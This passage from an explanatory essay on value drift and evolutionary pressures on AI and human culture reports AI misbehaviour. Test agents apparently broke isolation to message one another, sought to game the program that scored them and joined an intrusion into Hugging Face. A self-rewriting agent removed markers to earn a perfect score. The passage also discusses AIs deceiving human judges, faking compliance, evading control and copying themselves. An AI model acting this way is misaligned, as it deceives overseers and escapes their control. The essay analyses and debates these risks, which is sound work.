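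Several features of the simulation also affected how far the personas could drift. Every prompt restated the persona's assigned values, which would tend to pull it back toward them after each conversation, and described values as "deeply ingrained" and needing repeated engagement to change. But every turn also included a question about whether the persona wanted to adopt parts of the other speaker's outlook. The persona then received summaries of how its values had probably been affected, and these estimates might have caused more drift.

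The study had no comparison group of personas without contact, so it cannot show how much of the 2–6% came from conversation. It gives good evidence that assigning a value to an agent often fails, but much weaker evidence about how stable a value is once an agent has it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

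The records show that messages changed what agents did. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board while the intrusion was growing joined the intrusion, and some risked failing their own tasks to help others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four causes, and in Chassang's view, ideas spread from agent to agent as genes do. But about 95% of the participants were copies of one model, and OpenAI's technical report found that training had already rewarded cheating and improvised communication. In a sample of 100 agents that joined, 97 wanted information about the program that scored their tasks, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. Many may therefore have learned a new way to pursue a goal they already had. Agents that never found the board are a poor comparison, because 93% of the tasks discussed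 there came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. Some agents refused to take part, so sharing a model does not fully explain who joined. Brennan and colleagues write that the observations "do not establish how the agents acquired their behavior".

### Separating transmission from a shared disposition

Copies of one model may all shift toward the same value because they influence one another or because they respond alike to the same situation. An experiment can separate these causes by randomly assigning the value that an agent's partners hold.

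Suppose the value in question is concern for security as opposed to self-expression. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Instruct some agents, the "carriers", to favour security and others to favour self-expression. Question them in private and keep only those that express the assigned value.
2. Measure a set of learners that have no such instruction. Assign each at random to talk with security carriers, to talk with self-expression carriers, or to write about the same topics alone for the same number of turns.
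3. At regular intervals, copy each learner, question the copy and delete it. The original never encounters the questions.
4. Have a judge rate the answers in random order, without knowing which learner or stage they came from.

No agent leaves offspring, so selection cannot contribute. With invented figures, the possible causes predict these changes in the learners' concern for security:

| Cause | Alone | With security carriers | With self-expression carriers |
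|---|---|---|---|
| Shared disposition only | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Transmission only | 0 | +8 | −8 |
| Both | +10 | +18 | +2 |

Half the difference between the last two columns measures transmission, which is 8 points in the bottom row. The solitary learners show the shared disposition. An experimenter who ran only the groups with security carriers would see a rise of 18 points and might attribute all of it to contact. The design can also detect an effect of conversation itself, such as a tendency to become more moderate with any partner, because the average of the two contact groups would then differ from the result for solitary learners.

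The experiment should include several base models, because a result from one model could reflect only that model's disposition. Each model should carry each value equally often. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that when different models play the naming game together, the stronger model's convention takes over. If the strongest model always carried the security value, its influence would look like the appeal of security.

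Each group of agents that talk together should also count as one observation, since its members affect one another. A hundred learners in five groups provide five observations, and small groups can agree by chance, as Tanaka's did. Many small groups are therefore more informative than a few large ones.

Finally, the experimenter must check whether any change lasts. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) reports that communicating agents' influence on one another seemed to depend only on the current prompt, with nothing building up inside the agents. The experimenter could remove the carriers, give the learners unfamiliar choices, and test one copy of each learner with its conversation record and another without it. If a change appears only in the copy with the record, it is stored only in the text.

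## When a shift in values is an adaptation and when it is a loss

Even a perfect measurement of value drift doesn't show whether the change was for the better. Bailey's Ents survived a glut of coins by coming to value coins less. In the arithmetic market that charged for tokens, prompts with instructions to stay silent spread and accuracy collapsed. Most people would call the first change an adaptation and the second a loss, but both judgments depend on the standard used.

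### Four standards

| Standard | Ents that stop valuing coins | Agents that stop showing their working |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' values | Loss or gain, depending on what the founders wanted | Loss, since the founding prompt described an arithmetic service |
| Present members' values | Gain | Hard to apply |
| Survival | Gain | Gain, while nobody checks the answers |
| Outsiders' interests | No outsiders | Loss for anyone who needs a correct answer |

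The change is a loss if the founding Ents wanted descendants who shared their love of coins, but a gain if they only wanted coins collected, because a population that dies out collects none.

Judged by the present members' values, almost any change that has already happened counts as good. Foragers that prefer berries would regard a future on the coin road as a loss, but would welcome it once their coin coefficients had risen. Their later approval is therefore no evidence of whether the change was an improvement or a corruption. The present members' approval still matters, because they are the ones who have to live with their values.

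Biologists call a trait an adaptation when selection favoured it for its effect on survival or reproduction, whether or not anyone should welcome it. Whether a trait counts as an adaptation can also change with time. Silent prompts outlasted their rivals in a market where nobody checked the answers, but a real arithmetic service that was wrong nine times in ten would soon lose its customers. Survival can also conflict with the interests of outsiders. In Chassang's farming game, farms that kept their beer grew faster and humans went without.

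### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among AI systems will produce a change that is good for the systems' survival and bad for people. By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so, often, is a program that takes over someone's job. The argument has four premises:

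1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Developers and users adapt them to different purposes, new systems resemble the ones they came from, and some spread more than others.
2. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, because altruists help others to spread at their own expense.
3. The circumstances that make altruism pay among animals, such as shared genes and returned favours, will mostly be missing between advanced AIs and humans.
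4. Competition will keep people from overriding this process. Companies and armies that supervise their AIs closely will lose to those that hand over decisions.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with an agent told not to get caught. Suppose one task in a hundred offers a chance to break the law undetected for ten times the usual profit. Over a hundred tasks, the agent told not to get caught earns 109 units and the other earns 100. If agents spread in proportion to their profits, the higher-earning kind grows from 1% of the population to half in about 53 generations, although the two kinds behave identically on 99% of tasks.

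The broad definition of selfishness makes the second premise easier to accept but weakens the conclusion, because a program can spread by replacing clerks without resisting being switched off. Hendrycks adds that agents will tend to protect themselves because they can't reach their goals once they stop running, but that separate argument would apply even without selection.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have made many breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. They argue that Hendrycks shows only that AIs will undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, then draws conclusions that hold for blind selection, where nobody chooses what reproduces.

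In the law-breaking example, suppose people find and delete a tenth of the less scrupulous agents in every generation. The ratio of these agents to the others is then multiplied by 1.09 × 0.9, or about 0.98, each generation, so they slowly disappear. If people catch only 5%, the less scrupulous agents still take over, but they need about 132 generations to reach half the population. The break-even rate is about 8.3%. Whether selection favours selfishness or obedience therefore depends on how well people can recognise the agents they are trying to remove.

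Boudry and Friederich recognize that domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, since an army could deliberately breed lethal ones. They also consider whether competition between companies might erode safety without anyone intending it. Their counterexamples are aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial and national rivalry. Passengers want to survive their flights, regulators set standards, and an airline that neglects safety can go bankrupt. But plane crashes are hard to miss, so the comparison gives much more reason for optimism about AI failures that customers can see than about hidden ones.

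A clever AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders, but Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so selection has not explained where the selfishness came from. Their reply addresses deliberate scheming, but deception can also spread without a selfish motive. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If usefulness can earn a design up to 10 units and misleading the human judges can earn it up to 3 more, the highest score, 13, requires both. Harris proves that the population concentrates on the highest score it can reach if scores have an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of copies of itself.

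Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. Agents could then no longer succeed by fooling a human judge, but they could still score well without doing what the test is meant to measure. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) cites an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed made-up tool use. The charge per token in the arithmetic market had the same problem, although it was also objective.

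Domestication can also do harm when it produces the traits people select for. Like Boudry and Friederich, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the fear of domineering AIs, because people select AI for pleasing its users. It warns instead that a flattering AI will confirm people in unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They write that even very simple digital replicators reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios.

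In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers objections to the domestication analogy. One is that farmers select animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect human control over them, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, the trait that has kept humans in charge. Boudry replies that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Boudry and Friederich describe a chess program as having a narrow goal and no conception of what it is, and they expect developers to build systems that do understand what they are.

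Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in overall charge of AI reproduction. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, and later users may select for virality or for evading filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan, and because their aims differed, the varieties were less likely to converge on one type. On this view, harm from such models comes from what people want, as it does with cigarettes. That is a fair point about causes, but it does little to reassure someone who judges by the interests of outsiders.

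In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that human breeders can fail because they have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and rare disasters can go undetected. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of escaping 1,000 tests, but would occur about a hundred times in a million uses. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

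Boudry and Müller and colleagues agree on more than their exchange suggests. Boudry expects that self-copying AIs will eventually escape into the wild, supports measures against them, and accepts that imperfect attempts to remove them would favour the most resistant, as antibiotics do with bacteria. But Boudry expects a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, while Müller and colleagues think society might collapse. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty should not delay protection against irreversible damage. However, the declaration they quote refers to cost-effective measures, so the probability of the damage still matters.

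Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone defines measurable thresholds. Defining them would be harder to avoid under complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction, the remedy reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

In their 2026 paper *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao also consider evolving AI dangerous, but reject the usual reason. The token market shows how AI can be dangerous without being selfish. Pilgrim and colleagues note that its agents resembled Hendrycks's selfish AIs, giving useless answers at low cost, though none of them pursued an interest of its own. Whether to call them selfish depends partly on the definition, but a customer who relied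 on their answers would be harmed in either case.

### When cultural learning works and when it fails

Much of human culture is useful even though no breeder selects it. *The Cultural Niche*, a 2011 paper by Boyd, Richerson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, explains why. People can live in harsh places because they inherit know-how that no individual could work out alone. When ice trapped John Franklin's Arctic expedition in the 1840s, all 129 men died in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries.

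Learners often can't tell which parts of a tradition matter. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon process bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, wash, boil and wait for days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a sensible experimenter might drop the other steps and slowly poison the family. Copying every step protects people from an error they would take years to notice.

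Copying does not automatically help a population. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this with a simple model in 1988. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 points and finding it by trial and error uses up 4, so solitary learners end up with 6. Copiers avoid that loss and do very well while they are rare. As they become common, they increasingly copy one another's outdated habits, until only 60% of them have the right behaviour and they too average 6. The population is then no better off than if everyone had learned alone. Boyd and Richerson replied in 1995 that copying does raise the average score if people learn for themselves when that is easy and reliable, and copy when it isn't.

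Learners who are open to others' values can also adopt ones that spread well but leave their holders with fewer children. In *Not by Genes Alone* (2005), Richerson and Boyd argue that avoiding all such values would mean giving up much of what makes cultural learning useful.

Small populations face another problem. In a 2004 paper on Tasmania, Henrich modelled *N* learners who all try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck:

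change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much copies vary. If α is seven times β, skill grows in populations of more than about 616 people and declines in smaller ones. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, but other researchers dispute that explanation. The model applies less easily to values, because learners may not agree on who has the best ones.

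### Hanson's case against modern culture

The economist Robin Hanson argues that cultural evolution no longer works properly for some of the most important norms. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, Hanson separates practices that vary within a society from norms that a whole society shares. Firms still try many ways of making things, and the bad ones fail. But a norm that everyone in a society holds, such as when to marry or how many children to have, can be tested only against the norms of other societies.

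A few centuries ago, the world had many peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war destroyed some of them. Hanson argues that cultures have since merged, and that wealth and peace have protected cultures with harmful norms. Circumstances and norms also change faster now. Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women in more than half of all countries were having fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number needed to keep a population stable. At South Korea's 2024 rate of about 0.75, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the last.

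The Price equation shows why losing variety and weakening selection would be so harmful together. Its selection term is the product of how strongly a norm affects success and the variance between cultures. Suppose selection improves norms by 0.02 per generation on some scale and copying errors worsen them by 0.01, for a net gain of 0.01. If the differences between cultures halve, the variance falls to a quarter. If norms also matter half as much for success, selection contributes only 0.0025, and the net gain becomes a loss of 0.0075 per generation.

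One reply is that selection between whole societies was never fast enough to correct errors as Hanson claims. Using records from New Guinea, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995 that a useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread by the extinction of groups that lacked it. Faster processes that still operate, such as individual learning and the copying of successful neighbours, must have corrected many errors. From 1989, for example, much of eastern Europe abandoned central planning without any society dying out.

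Copying neighbours works only if some neighbour does better and people agree on what "better" means. If nearly all rich countries have low birth rates, there are few obvious models to copy. People who measure success by income and education may also keep copying the norms that go with small families.

A second reply rejects Hanson's standard, which judges norms by whether they help a culture last. A woman who prefers one child and a career may reasonably judge norms by how they affect her own life. Hanson can answer that values disappear along with the people who hold them, so anyone who wants science or equality between the sexes to continue has a reason to care about survival too. But this answer makes survival a means to other things, and it doesn't settle how much of those things to give up for survival.

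It's also possible that selection is already correcting the trend. North America has about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. If that continued and the rest of the US population stayed at about 340 million, the Amish would equal it in about two centuries. They would have to keep having large families and keep most of their children in the community. Hanson takes this kind of replacement seriously but regards it as a loss, because much of modern civilisation would disappear along with the people replaced.

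### Where the sides part

The Amish figures complicate the claim that selection on modern norms is weak. A group that doubles while its neighbours shrink is under strong selection, though the pressure that once removed whole societies quickly has weakened. Nobody has measured the corresponding figures for AI outside the laboratory. Useful evidence would include which models and prompts companies discontinue, which they copy, and whether copying favours models and prompts that ignore users' interests. Researchers would also need a neutral condition for comparison.

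The AI dispute is mainly about control over copying. Developers still decide which models to release, which supports Boudry, while public weights and self-copying support Müller and colleagues. Lo and Zhao show that weak penalties don't deter selfish behaviour, and that very strong ones can make faking compliance or evading control more worthwhile than complying if evaluation is imperfect. Good conduct established by restrictions erodes once they end, unless something else rewards it. Evidence that developers' tests predict behaviour in unsupervised use would strengthen the case for domestication.

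Selection needs variety, whether it favours useful norms or selfish ones. Hanson wants more variety so that better norms can win, while Hendrycks expects it to help selfish AIs win. In Henrich's model, large, connected populations keep skills better than small, isolated ones. This need not contradict Hanson, because population size in the model means the number of people who can learn from one another, while Hanson is concerned with the number of independent experiments. Merging ten societies gives people more others to learn from but leaves fewer independent experiments. The outcome for a particular norm depends on whether individuals can see its effects for themselves or the effects appear only at the level of whole societies.

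The choice between preserving values and letting them change depends most on whether errors can be reversed, because either policy can make an error permanent. Manioc processing illustrates the case for preservation, since people may discard something good before they understand what it was for, and their successors may not miss it. But preservation can also lock in bad values. Fixed rewards proved fatal to Bailey's Ents, and founders can be morally wrong. Many societies once accepted slavery, and anyone with the power to fix such a society's values permanently would have preserved slavery too.

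A population can sometimes return to old conditions. The review *Getting Back to Nature* reports that domestic animals and plants have established themselves in the wild despite changes that made them less suited to it. Bailey's dormant reward for vitamins also revived, but only because vitamins helped the Ents to breed. A value that puts its holders at a disadvantage would need outside help to return.

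A developer can supply that help cheaply by storing an old model and running it again, as long as the newer copies can still be recalled. People can't store a culture this way, because writing can preserve a description of a norm, but learning to care about the norm usually takes contact with people who still live by it.
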